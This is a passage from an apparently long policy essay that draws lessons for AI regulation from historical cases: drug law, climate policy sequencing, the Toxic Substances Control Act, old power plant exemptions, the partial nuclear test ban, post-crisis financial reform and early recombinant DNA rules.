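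Legislators already have plenty of AI bills to bring forward after a disaster, but they lack a national agency like the FDA, with decades of enforcement experience and the standing to tell Congress what went wrong. Harm from AI may also be harder to attribute. Doctors could connect the elixir to its victims within days because identifiable patients had died after taking one company's product. An AI system that helped someone carry out an attack might be only one of several causes, and its developer could dispute how much it mattered. Waiting for a disaster is also a much worse plan if the first one could kill millions of people, rather than the 105 killed by the elixir.

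Even the drug laws look weaker once enforcement is considered. Each time Congress passed a significant drug reform, it gave the FDA too little money to carry out the changes, according to the magazine Distillations. A state would repeat this mistake if it added audits and testing to its AI law without hiring staff to review the results.

### Climate policy sequencing

Some climate policy researchers recommend designing a first rule mainly to make a stricter one possible, an approach they call policy sequencing. Nobody seems to have done this in the ozone and drug cases. Many economists think a carbon price, set through a tax or tradable permits, is the cheapest way to cut emissions, but it attracts opposition because it visibly raises the cost of energy. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), observe that California and the European Union first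 promoted clean energy in other ways. This built up industries with an interest in further climate policy and made clean technology cheaper.

Pahle and colleagues turned this observation into advice in a 2018 paper based on Germany and California. They advised policymakers to identify the obstacle to a stricter policy, then choose a current policy that removes it, as a co-author explained in Legal Planet's *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2018). If clean technology is too expensive, policymakers can subsidize it. A domestic subsidy may not help much if the obstacle is fear that other countries will do nothing. For Germany, the researchers suggested closing some coal plants by regulation first and raising the carbon price over the following decade, according to PIK's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*.

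This idea implies that a weak policy is a useful first step only if someone can name the obstacle it removes. Even then, Meckling and colleagues warn that companies may capture too much public money and that early policies can lock in the wrong choices. A company that depends on subsidies may also prefer larger subsidies to a carbon price.

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, tested whether countries follow such a sequence. They sorted a database of climate policies in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters into eight types, such as subsidies, regulation and carbon pricing. They then examined the order in which countries adopted each type in six parts of the economy. In 12 of the 15 countries with a national carbon price, pricing tended to come after all seven other types.

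Linsenmeier and colleagues also gave each country a score from 0 to 48, with one point for every type of policy it had used in each part of the economy. When countries adopted a carbon price, they scored 29.5 on average, about 11 points higher than randomly chosen countries that had no carbon price that year. Adopters with higher scores also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result was less robust.

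These findings fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that early policies caused the later ones. The link between a country's score and carbon pricing shrank when Linsenmeier and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as income and fossil fuel reserves. A government that already planned a carbon price might have introduced subsidies first to prepare for it. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the relationship is not necessarily causal.

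The sample gives further reason for doubt, because five of the 15 countries got their carbon price from the same EU decision and so are not independent cases. The data also left out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland, which were pioneers of carbon pricing, because their records were incomplete. Including them might have weakened the pattern of pricing coming last. "Regulation" also covers many measures, while carbon pricing is a single type of measure, so most countries would probably have used some kind of regulation first even if neither affected the other.

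The United States is the main counterexample. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered large tax credits for clean energy and electric cars. Much of the resulting investment went to districts with Republican representatives, and some of them asked their leaders to keep the credits, as the theory predicts. But in July 2025 nearly all of those who had asked voted for a law that ended the credits for electric cars and phased out those for wind and solar power early. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. Congress had not followed the subsidies with a national carbon price.

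The reversals show that new supporters can still lose to party loyalty. They don't refute the theory, because the tax credits were less than three years old, and laws and programs are most vulnerable in their first decade. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* notes that subsidies and regulation helped bring about enormous falls in the cost of solar power, wind power and batteries. Congress can't repeal those falls, so a first rule that makes a technology cheaper can help a later government even if the rule itself does not survive.

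For AI, sequencing would mean choosing a first rule because it removes a particular obstacle to a stricter one. If legislators reject mandatory safety tests because good tests don't exist, they could first fund their development. If they reject licensing because no official could judge an application, they could first hire and train staff. A duty to publish safety plans may help with a lack of information, but it does little to ease the fear that foreign rivals will get ahead.

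AI rules are also less likely than clean energy subsidies to create powerful supporters. Solar companies compete with coal companies, so they gain when coal faces stricter rules. AI auditors, however, sell audits to the developers themselves. They would profit from a law that required more audits but have less reason to support one that stopped their customers from building the most dangerous models.

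## Cases where gaps in a first rule lasted for decades

Some first rules kept their largest gaps for 20 years or more. The US law on toxic chemicals left most existing chemicals unexamined, the Clean Air Act held old power plants to looser standards, and a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Because these are famous cases, they can help explain why gaps persist but not how often they do.

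### The Toxic Substances Control Act

In 1971 the Nixon administration proposed a law to control dangerous chemicals before they caused harm, instead of treating them as pollution afterward. Industry and environmental groups both objected, and a long stalemate followed. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, Congress agreed to several compromises in 1976, just before adjourning in an election year. The resulting Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over most industrial chemicals.

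Under the act, a company that wanted to sell a new chemical had to notify the EPA, which had 90 days to object. But about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, according to GAO, and companies could keep selling them without providing any safety data.

The EPA could still order tests of an existing chemical or restrict its use, but both were very difficult in practice. To order tests, it had to find that the chemical might present an "unreasonable risk". *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) points out that the EPA often needed the test results to make that finding. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to weigh the risk against the costs of acting and then choose the "least burdensome" rule that would deal with the risk.

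By 1994 the EPA had reviewed the risks of only about 2% of 62,000 chemicals, according to GAO. By 2006 it had required testing of fewer than 200. In the 33 years to 2009, it restricted five existing chemicals.

The EPA's most ambitious attempt to use the act concerned asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other diseases. It started work on a rule in 1979 and in 1989 issued a phased ban on most products containing asbestos. Companies sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the ban. McLean (2020), in *Three Years After*, describes the court's main objections:

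- The EPA had compared only two options, a ban and no further regulation. To prove that a ban was the least burdensome solution, it also needed to assess milder measures, such as warning labels, and show that they were inadequate.
- It had not properly considered the dangers of substitutes. Some of these also caused cancer, and brakes made without asbestos might have led to more road deaths.
- The costs were too high. By the court's figures, parts of the ban would have cost $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years.
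- The EPA had relied on lives it expected to save after 2000 to justify the costs, without putting a number on them.

The first objection explains why the "least burdensome" test was so hard to pass. An agency that wants to ban something has to study every weaker option, and its opponents can always suggest another. The last objection would be a particular problem for AI rules, because regulators who had to justify each restriction by its measurable benefits would struggle to restrict a model to prevent a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

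After this defeat, the EPA largely stopped trying to restrict existing chemicals and concentrated on new ones. It did not issue another final rule of this kind until 2019. The court agreed that the EPA could use the act to regulate asbestos, but it made an already demanding test almost impossible to meet.

Congress could have removed the barrier by deleting a few words. Its own auditors had documented the problem 22 years before the reform and later recommended giving the EPA more power. Good evidence that a rule is failing is therefore not always enough to get it fixed, as FDA officials had already found with the 1906 drug act.

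### Why reform passed in 2016

Members of Congress introduced at least one bill to amend the act in every Congress from 2005 onward. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, was the most persistent sponsor. After Lautenberg died in 2013, the Republican David Vitter and the Democrat Tom Udall took over the effort. In 2016 their bill passed the House by 403 votes to 12 and the Senate by voice vote.

The main change since the 1990s was that the chemical industry had come to want a new federal law, partly because states had begun to regulate chemicals that the EPA had not. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that some large manufacturers already objected to the resulting patchwork of state rules. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* also attributes the industry's support to declining public confidence in the EPA's assessments and growing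 market pressure on companies to stop using certain chemicals.

The council is a trade group describing a law it had supported, so it has reason to present the industry's motives favorably. But the objections to state laws date from at least nine years before the reform, so the council probably did not invent this motive afterward. Frontier AI developers that face several state laws have a similar reason to want a single federal one.

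Both sides gained something from the 2016 law. The EPA must now ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, although it still considers them when choosing how to reduce the risk. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement, made it easier for the EPA to order testing and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. The EPA must also make a safety finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale.

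In return, the industry got broader preemption of state law. Once the EPA makes a final decision on a chemical, states generally can't regulate the same uses differently. Hunton's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* (2026) explains that this applies even if the EPA decides a use is safe. States must also pause most new restrictions while the EPA is evaluating a chemical. They kept any restrictions adopted before April 22, 2016, and their power to require reporting and monitoring. They can also apply for waivers.

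Because most of this preemption depends on the EPA finishing its work on a chemical, the industry can't get the full benefit if the agency does nothing. In 2026 Marrapese and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises chemical companies, wrote that the promised preemption had not yet materialized. A law that barred state rules immediately would have given the industry that benefit even if the EPA never restricted anything. But companies would also benefit if the EPA quickly declared their products safe, so this design doesn't guarantee strict regulation.

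The reform made the EPA more active. By early 2026 it had completed rules for ten existing chemicals, including bans on many uses of asbestos and several solvents, and was considering or reviewing another 42. These are still a tiny share of the chemicals that were on the market in 1979, though many of those are no longer used and many others are probably harmless.

### Attempts to reopen the 2016 law

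In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the court that had rejected the asbestos ban in 1991, struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The rule had banned 40 uses and strictly limited 13 others. According to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026), the court held that the EPA must assess the risk of each use separately and take protective equipment into account if there is good evidence that workers wear it. The court also said that the EPA had to show a ban was necessary and that the agency had not meaningfully considered alternatives.

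That last requirement resembles the test Congress removed in 2016. The decision binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit's region, but if other courts follow it, the EPA may have to redo many of its evaluations. The parties have until December 14 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The EPA did better in a second case on November 19, when a different panel of the Fifth Circuit dismissed challenges to the 2024 rule banning several uses of chrysotile asbestos because none of the challengers had proved a right to sue. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) notes that the rule stays in force but the court did not decide whether it was lawful. The EPA had started work on an asbestos ban 47 years before the ruling.

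Republicans in Congress have also tried to loosen the law. A House draft released in January 2026 would narrow the uses that the EPA has to consider, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). A Senate draft followed in February. It would require the EPA to find only that a new chemical "is not likely to" present an unreasonable risk, rather than that it "will not", according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Supporters argue that slow reviews drive investment abroad. At the Senate hearing, some Democrats were open to faster reviews, but none fully supported the draft.

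The drafts appeared in 2026 because the EPA's authority to charge companies for its reviews was due to expire on September 30. SOCMA (2026), a trade group for chemical manufacturers, called the renewal a rare opportunity and urged Congress to change the review of new chemicals at the same time. Congress instead extended the fee authority until December 11 and postponed the amendments, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fee authority but probably wouldn't make larger changes.

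The duties in the 2016 law are permanent, but part of the money to enforce them expires unless it is renewed. Opponents can use each renewal to demand changes to the duties. By mid-2026 the EPA was also falling further behind its deadlines, according to Mondaq's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), and a former head of its chemicals office told the Senate that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year.

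### Old power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to meet national emission standards. It left existing plants mostly to the states, which often let them pollute far more. In *Struggling for Air* (2016), Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call this exemption the act's tragic flaw. Legislators had expected the gap to disappear by itself as the old plants wore out and closed.

But the exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. Suppose an old coal plant produces electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour and a new one could produce it for $27, including the cost of construction, so the owner would save money by replacing the old plant. If the law requires pollution controls that add $5 at the new plant only, the new plant's electricity costs $32 and the owner keeps the old one. If both plants needed the controls, the old plant's electricity would cost at least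 $35 and the owner would still replace it.

In 1977 Congress tried to limit the exemption for old plants. An owner who modified a plant in a way that significantly increased its pollution would have to install modern controls, but routine maintenance didn't count as a modification. The EPA and the power companies then argued for decades about what was routine. In 1999 the federal government sued several companies, claiming they had rebuilt old plants piece by piece without adding controls. In 2003 the Bush administration tried to exempt many equipment replacements, and a court struck down that rule in 2006.

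The dispute over modifications has continued. More recently, environmental groups challenged the EPA's method for deciding which changes trigger a new review, and a federal appeals court sided with the agency, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

Economists have tested whether the exemption kept old plants open. In *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that the stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years, but they found no statistically significant effect of this aging on emissions.

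In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found that when the government began enforcing the modification rule more strictly, owners invested less in the old plants most at risk of losing their exemption. They found no clear effect on emissions. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that the exemption changed what owners did, but much weaker evidence that it made the air dirtier than it would have been if Congress had regulated no power plants at all.

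Congress partly closed the gap in 1990, when it capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants, including old ones. It gave existing plants most of the tradable permits for free, so the companies that lost an exemption received something valuable in exchange, as the chemical industry did in 2016.

### Underground nuclear tests

In the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. The main obstacle was verification, because an underground explosion could look like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

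The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did little to slow weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, almost all of them underground, which the treaty still allowed. President Kennedy had won the support of military leaders and skeptical senators partly by promising a vigorous underground testing program and strong weapons laboratories.

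Public concern about nuclear weapons fell sharply at around the same time. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which the share of Americans naming nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem dropped from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1964. Boyer thought the treaty contributed by making the danger seem smaller than it was. Fallout was the part of the arms race that ordinary people could picture harming their children, and underground tests produced little of it.

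This looks like crowding out, but the polls can't establish the cause. Relations with the Soviet Union improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which could have reduced fear of war without any treaty. Boyer also wrote that the Vietnam War drew activists' attention away from nuclear weapons. Interest might have faded anyway, as it does in Downs's attention cycle.

Defenders of the treaty reply that it prepared the way for stronger ones. Its preamble committed the three governments to seek an end to all tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeated that aim. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground tests. In 1996 the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

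The comprehensive test ban treaty came 33 years after the partial one, so this is a weak success at best. The United States and Russia had already stopped testing by the end of 1992, probably more because the Cold War had ended than because of a promise made in 1963. Better instruments for detecting explosions had also reduced the verification problem that originally blocked a full ban.

The partial test ban treaty could be amended to close its gap, but the countries that benefited from the gap could block the change. In 1991 other members held a conference to turn the treaty into a comprehensive ban. Any amendment needed the consent of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain were opposed. The 1996 comprehensive treaty has a similar weakness. It can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not. The US Senate rejected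 it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

By contrast, under the Montreal Protocol a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on listed chemicals for every member. A review procedure is much less useful if those who benefit most from a gap can each veto closing it.

### Whether the first rule caused the gap

Whether a first rule is to blame for a lasting gap depends on what would have happened if the rule had never passed.

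| Gap | Likely situation without the first rule | What the first rule may have added |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals | Companies sell them without federal review | An advantage over new chemicals, which faced review |
| Old power plants | Plants pollute until their owners replace them | A reason to replace them later |
| Underground tests | Governments keep testing, partly in the atmosphere | Less public pressure for a full ban |

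The power plant case has the best evidence that a first rule made its own gap worse, because economists measured the delay in replacing equipment. The evidence on nuclear tests is only suggestive. Governments could not agree on a full test ban in 1963, mainly because of a dispute over inspections, so holding out for one would probably have meant more fallout for at least several years.

Companies were already selling untested chemicals before TSCA, and the stalemate before 1976 suggests that Congress would not have passed a much stronger law that year. What would have happened later is less clear. Without a federal law in the 1980s, states might have acted sooner, or a scandal might have led to a stricter federal law. Congress might also have done nothing, leaving the EPA without even the power to review new chemicals.

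In all three cases, a powerful group had a strong interest in keeping the gap. Chemical makers avoided the cost of testing existing chemicals, power companies had cheap old plants that new competitors could not match, and weapons laboratories had testing programs to protect. However, these groups were already powerful before the first rule passed and had helped shape it, so their earlier power, rather than the exemption, may explain part of their later success in defending the gap. The exemption's effect is clearest for power plants, because stricter rules for new plants made the old ones more valuable to their owners.

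An exemption for existing AI models would probably end sooner than one for existing power plants, because developers replace their models within a year or two, while a coal plant can run for half a century. But it would last much longer if developers could release new models as updates to exempt ones. Regulators would then have to argue with developers over what counts as an update, as the EPA did with power companies over what counts as routine maintenance. Exemptions for a type of company or use would not end when models are replaced, so they are more likely to become permanent.

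## Cases where safety rules were loosened

Governments sometimes weaken a safety rule because they have learned that the danger is smaller than they feared, and sometimes because the companies it covers kept lobbying after the rule's supporters had turned to other issues. These reasons are hard to tell apart because officials who give in to lobbying usually say they have learned something. The evidence is mixed both for US financial law, which critics often cite as a case of lobbying, and for the 1970s guidelines on recombinant DNA, a standard example of learning.

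### Two accounts of financial reform

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee describes a cycle he calls the "regulatory sine curve". After a crash, politicians organize angry, scattered investors long enough to pass a law. The public then loses interest, and the financial industry regains the advantage that Olson's theory predicts for small, well-funded groups. Regulators write vague rules and enforce them timidly, and eventually Congress weakens the law. Coffee thinks this is especially likely for rules against systemic risk, the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others. Even groups that normally represent investors may side with the banks on these rules, because safer banking can mean less lending and fewer jobs.

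Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, argues that financial regulation instead grows with each crisis. Congress passes major financial laws only during crises, when it knows little about what went wrong. It therefore adopts proposals that were already available, and these often fit the problem badly. The US system of checks and balances then makes the mistakes very hard to remove.

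Coffee and Romano also disagree about who has power. Coffee sees an organized industry facing a disorganized public. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, replies that labor unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on financial rules all the time, and that businesses are often divided. Romano also calls Coffee inconsistent for claiming both that agencies soon fix the flaws in crisis laws and that industry pressure leads agencies to gut those laws. But both could be true, because an agency under constant industry pressure might remove good requirements as well as bad ones.

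Neither theory predicts how long a law will last. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the cycle to 1720, when the British Parliament responded to a crash by banning companies without a royal charter. That ban lasted until the Industrial Revolution. The US securities laws of the 1930s went largely unchanged for half a century, while cuts to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 began within a few years. Coffee's theory is hard to refute if erosion can start after two years or a hundred. Romano's theory has a similar problem, because a law that Congress repeals after decades is evidence both that change is slow and that it happens.

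### Audits of internal controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. One provision required auditors to report on a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. The act did not explicitly require a full audit of these controls, but in 2004 a new oversight board for auditors did. These audits were expensive, especially for small companies. According to Romano, Congress had copied the provision from a 1991 banking law without analyzing whether it suited every type of public company.

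The oversight board adopted a less demanding standard a few years later. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened many other rules, permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the audit. In 2012 the JOBS Act exempted recently listed firms with less than about $1 billion in yearly revenue ("emerging growth companies") for up to five years.

Coffee cites these changes as evidence that flaws in crisis laws get fixed quickly. Romano points out that exempting only the smallest firms took eight years and an act of Congress, and that regulators often acted because Congress was threatening to act itself.

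Large public companies still have to pay for the audit, which supports Romano's view that the main duty is durable. The record also gives some support to Coffee's view that exemptions spread. The 2010 exemption covered companies for which the audit was unusually expensive relative to their size. The 2012 exemption went much further, and Congress justified it mainly as a way to encourage companies to sell shares to the public. That may be a good reason to change the rule, but it doesn't show that young companies need reliable accounts any less.

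### Pay, trading and supervision under Dodd-Frank

Coffee's clearest example of erosion is a section of the Dodd-Frank Act requiring regulators to prohibit pay arrangements that encouraged bankers to take inappropriate risks. Large bonuses had encouraged bankers to keep making risky deals. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 but still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses.

In 2011, regulators proposed rules that would have delayed part of top executives' bonuses at large banks, so that the bank could take the money back if a deal went wrong. Each bank's board would have decided which other employees could cause serious losses, so a board could have left out the bank's star traders. Regulators adopted neither these rules nor a 2016 revision that was tougher in some respects, and the Trump administration then shelved the project. Several agencies tried again in 2024, but the Federal Reserve, the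 US central bank and a main bank regulator, did not join them. The section has never taken effect, even though Congress did not repeal it.

But regulators sometimes finish a rule after a long delay. Another section of the act required listed companies to recover bonuses based on incorrect accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission completed that rule in 2022, 12 years after the act passed.

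The act also contained the Volcker rule, which bars banks from proprietary trading, or speculating in securities for their own profit. Regulators did not put it into effect until 2015. In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets. In 2019 regulators stopped presuming that a bank was speculating if it held a security for less than 60 days.

Coffee admits that this kind of trading did not cause the 2008 crisis. Romano therefore sees the rule as a typical ready-made solution to a different problem. Coffee still thinks the rule was sensible, because crashes have unexpected causes and banks should take fewer risks of every kind. So the two could agree on what caused the crisis and still disagree about whether loosening the rule was a mistake.

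Finally, the act required closer supervision, stress tests (simulations of how a bank would fare in a severe recession) and stricter limits on borrowing for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks from these requirements. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion.

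Coffee concedes that the original threshold was probably too low but thinks the new one may be too high. Countrywide, the largest US subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the two.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the capital rules

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) also fell between the two thresholds. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that banks like SVB posed little systemic risk. By the end of 2022 it had more than $200 billion in assets. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, and regulators closed it the next day. The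 government then protected all of the bank's depositors, including the uninsured, because it feared the panic would spread.

According to an internal review led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, the 2018 law and the way the Federal Reserve applied it contributed to SVB's failure. The earlier liquidity rule had required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of withdrawals. By the review's estimate, SVB would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022.

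A new review, which the Federal Reserve commissioned from the consulting firm Starling, found instead that the 2018 changes did not cause supervisors' delay in acting, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). It found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and blamed a culture in which staff avoided acting unless they were certain. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, announced the findings without releasing the full report. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had questioned the firm's ties to an earlier vice chair, accused it of trying to "rewrite history". According to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026), the preliminary findings mostly reassess three earlier government reviews.

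The two reviews conflict less than they appear to in the political argument. Even if supervisors were slow for reasons unrelated to the 2018 law, stricter rules could still have forced the bank to hold more liquid assets or exposed the problem earlier. The finding that supervisors were slow therefore doesn't show that raising the threshold was harmless.

After the failures, regulators tried to tighten the rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. In 2023 Barr proposed raising capital requirements by up to about 20% for some banks. *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* (Schroeder, 2026) calls the banks' response an unprecedented campaign. It won over many lawmakers and divided the regulators. In September 2024 Barr offered to reduce the increase for the largest banks to about 9%, but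 regulators had adopted neither proposal when President Trump returned to office.

Regulators have since reversed direction, and in November 2025 they relaxed a capital requirement that ignores how risky a bank's assets are. They argued that the requirement discouraged large banks from trading safe government bonds. The change reduced required capital by less than 2% at the banks' parent companies and by more at some of their subsidiaries, according to Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026).

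In March 2026 the regulators proposed broader cuts, which Federal Reserve staff estimated would reduce required capital by 4.8% at the largest banks, 5.2% at large regional banks and 7.8% at smaller ones (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026). Bowman said the original reforms had been necessary, but experience had shown that some requirements on low-risk activities were excessive. Barr cast the only vote against the proposals at the Federal Reserve and called them "unnecessary and unwise". Bowman testified on December 1 that the final vote should come by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

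Disasters do not always produce lasting reform. Three large banks failed in the spring of 2023, and within three years regulators were proposing capital requirements lower than those in place before the failures. This may be partly because the government rescued depositors, so few voters lost money.

It is also a problem for a strict version of Romano's iron law, because regulators can change capital requirements without a vote in Congress. Checks and balances protect what Congress writes into a statute much more than what it leaves to an agency.

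### Measuring the statute or its application

Coffee and Romano disagree largely because Romano emphasizes the laws that remain on the books, while Coffee emphasizes what regulators do with them.

| Rule | What the statute requires | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-control audits | Still covers large companies; exempts the smallest and many new ones | The oversight board made the audit less demanding |
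| Bankers' pay | Unchanged since 2010 | Regulators never adopted the rules |
| Volcker rule | Still in force; exempts most small banks | Regulators dropped the 60-day presumption |
| Closer supervision | Threshold rose from $50 billion to $250 billion | The Federal Reserve applies lighter rules to most banks below the new threshold |
| Bank capital | Leaves most of the detail to regulators | Requirements rose sharply after 2008, and regulators now propose to cut them |

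Judged only by the text, the pay provision is the most durable of the five, although it has had the least effect.

Whether a rule seems to have weakened also depends on the starting year. According to Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins* (2026), large banks hold more than twice as much capital as they did before the 2008 crisis. If a bank raised its capital from $100 to $200 and then cut it by 4.8%, it would still have about $190. The rule is weaker than it was at its peak, as Coffee would predict, but still much stronger than in 2007, which fits Romano's ratchet. People arguing about whether an AI rule has eroded could likewise misunderstand each other unless they say which year they are comparing it with.

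Enforcement by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created, has depended more on which party controlled the government than on how recently a crisis occurred. The bureau therefore fits neither theory well. In 2018 Coffee described it as in a "deep freeze" under a director who had called it a joke. It became active again after President Biden took office in 2021, without a new financial crisis. In 2025 the second Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff, and Congress cut its funding cap by almost half. This pattern agrees with the statistical finding that programs are at greater risk when their opponents gain power.

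Differences between regulators may matter too. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compared US reforms in banking and asset management from 2008 to 2018 and found that existing theories could not explain why the reforms' strictness varied between the two industries and over time. James attributes this variation to regulators' beliefs about the purpose of financial regulation, combined with concern for their reputation.

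### Groups that resisted erosion

In *After Dodd-Frank* (2016), Nicholas Ziegler and John Woolley found that small advocacy groups opposed the financial industry much more successfully than theories of business power predict. They studied how regulators wrote the Dodd-Frank rules on systemic risk and on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The industry did not dominate that process, though it should have if Coffee were right that no organized group speaks for the public after a crisis.

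These groups could not match the banks' spending, but they kept attention on the reform's goals and hired people who could argue about technical details. They also worked with sympathetic academics, officials and others in what Ziegler and Woolley call a "stability alliance". Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR in the News* (2013) quotes a journalist's praise for such groups' detailed comments to regulators. The group is reporting praise for its own work, but Ziegler and Woolley's research supports the claim that the comments mattered.

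Consumer groups had also won an earlier fight, when Congress created the consumer bureau. Kastner notes in *Tracing policy influence of diffuse interests* that the bureau's supporters would normally have seemed much weaker than its opponents.

Some of these successes did not last. Dodd-Frank let a council of regulators place large nonbank financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council chose four, but by the end of 2018 none was still covered. One had sold most of its lending business, which is a good reason to stop supervising it closely. Another challenged its supervision in court and won, and the council released the other two.

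Advocacy groups seem able to delay the erosion of safety rules and influence technical rules, but they have more difficulty when a hostile administration takes over. Better Markets, a group founded after the 2008 crisis, has sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman, alleging that Bowman met secretly with the heads of large banks to manipulate the new capital rules. The Fed and Bowman have asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

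An AI safety group with a few people who understand model testing could have a similar influence on an agency's rules if the agency publishes drafts and invites comments. Outsiders have no such opportunity with a company's own safety framework if the law lets the company rewrite it whenever it likes.

### Why European rules might last longer

In 2018 Coffee saw little sign that Europe was reversing the reforms it had passed after the financial crisis. Europe had passed them more slowly, and arguably did less at first, but it was also slower to undo them. At the time, the European Commission even wanted to give the EU's banking authority more power to enforce rules against money laundering.

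Coffee's main explanation is that power in the EU is divided, a familiar argument about veto points. In the United States, one party can win the presidency and Congress and then reverse the other party's work. No party operates across the whole EU in the same way, and no single election replaces most of the people who make its laws. Lobbyists who persuade the French or German government still have to persuade many others.

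The EU's limit on bankers' bonuses gives some support to this view. Since 2014 the EU has generally capped a banker's bonus at the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders approve. The EU has kept the limit, but Britain, which had opposed it from the beginning, abolished it in 2023 after leaving the EU. Membership therefore protected a rule that Britain wanted to remove, although Britain has an unusually large financial industry and might have been a special case.

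Coffee was unsure whether Europe's rules would last. He thought Europe might have been too busy with Britain's departure to deregulate, or might have been going through the same cycle more slowly. The EU has since twice postponed new capital rules for banks' trading, most recently until 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted its own version. Divided power does not protect a rule when member governments all worry about the same foreign competitors.

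### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. They mainly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some scientists feared that bacteria carrying a gene from a tumor virus could escape from a laboratory and spread.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Scientists appear to have complied.

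About 140 scientists from several countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Laboratories would use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. But the scientists had almost no data on the danger, so their estimates were largely guesses.

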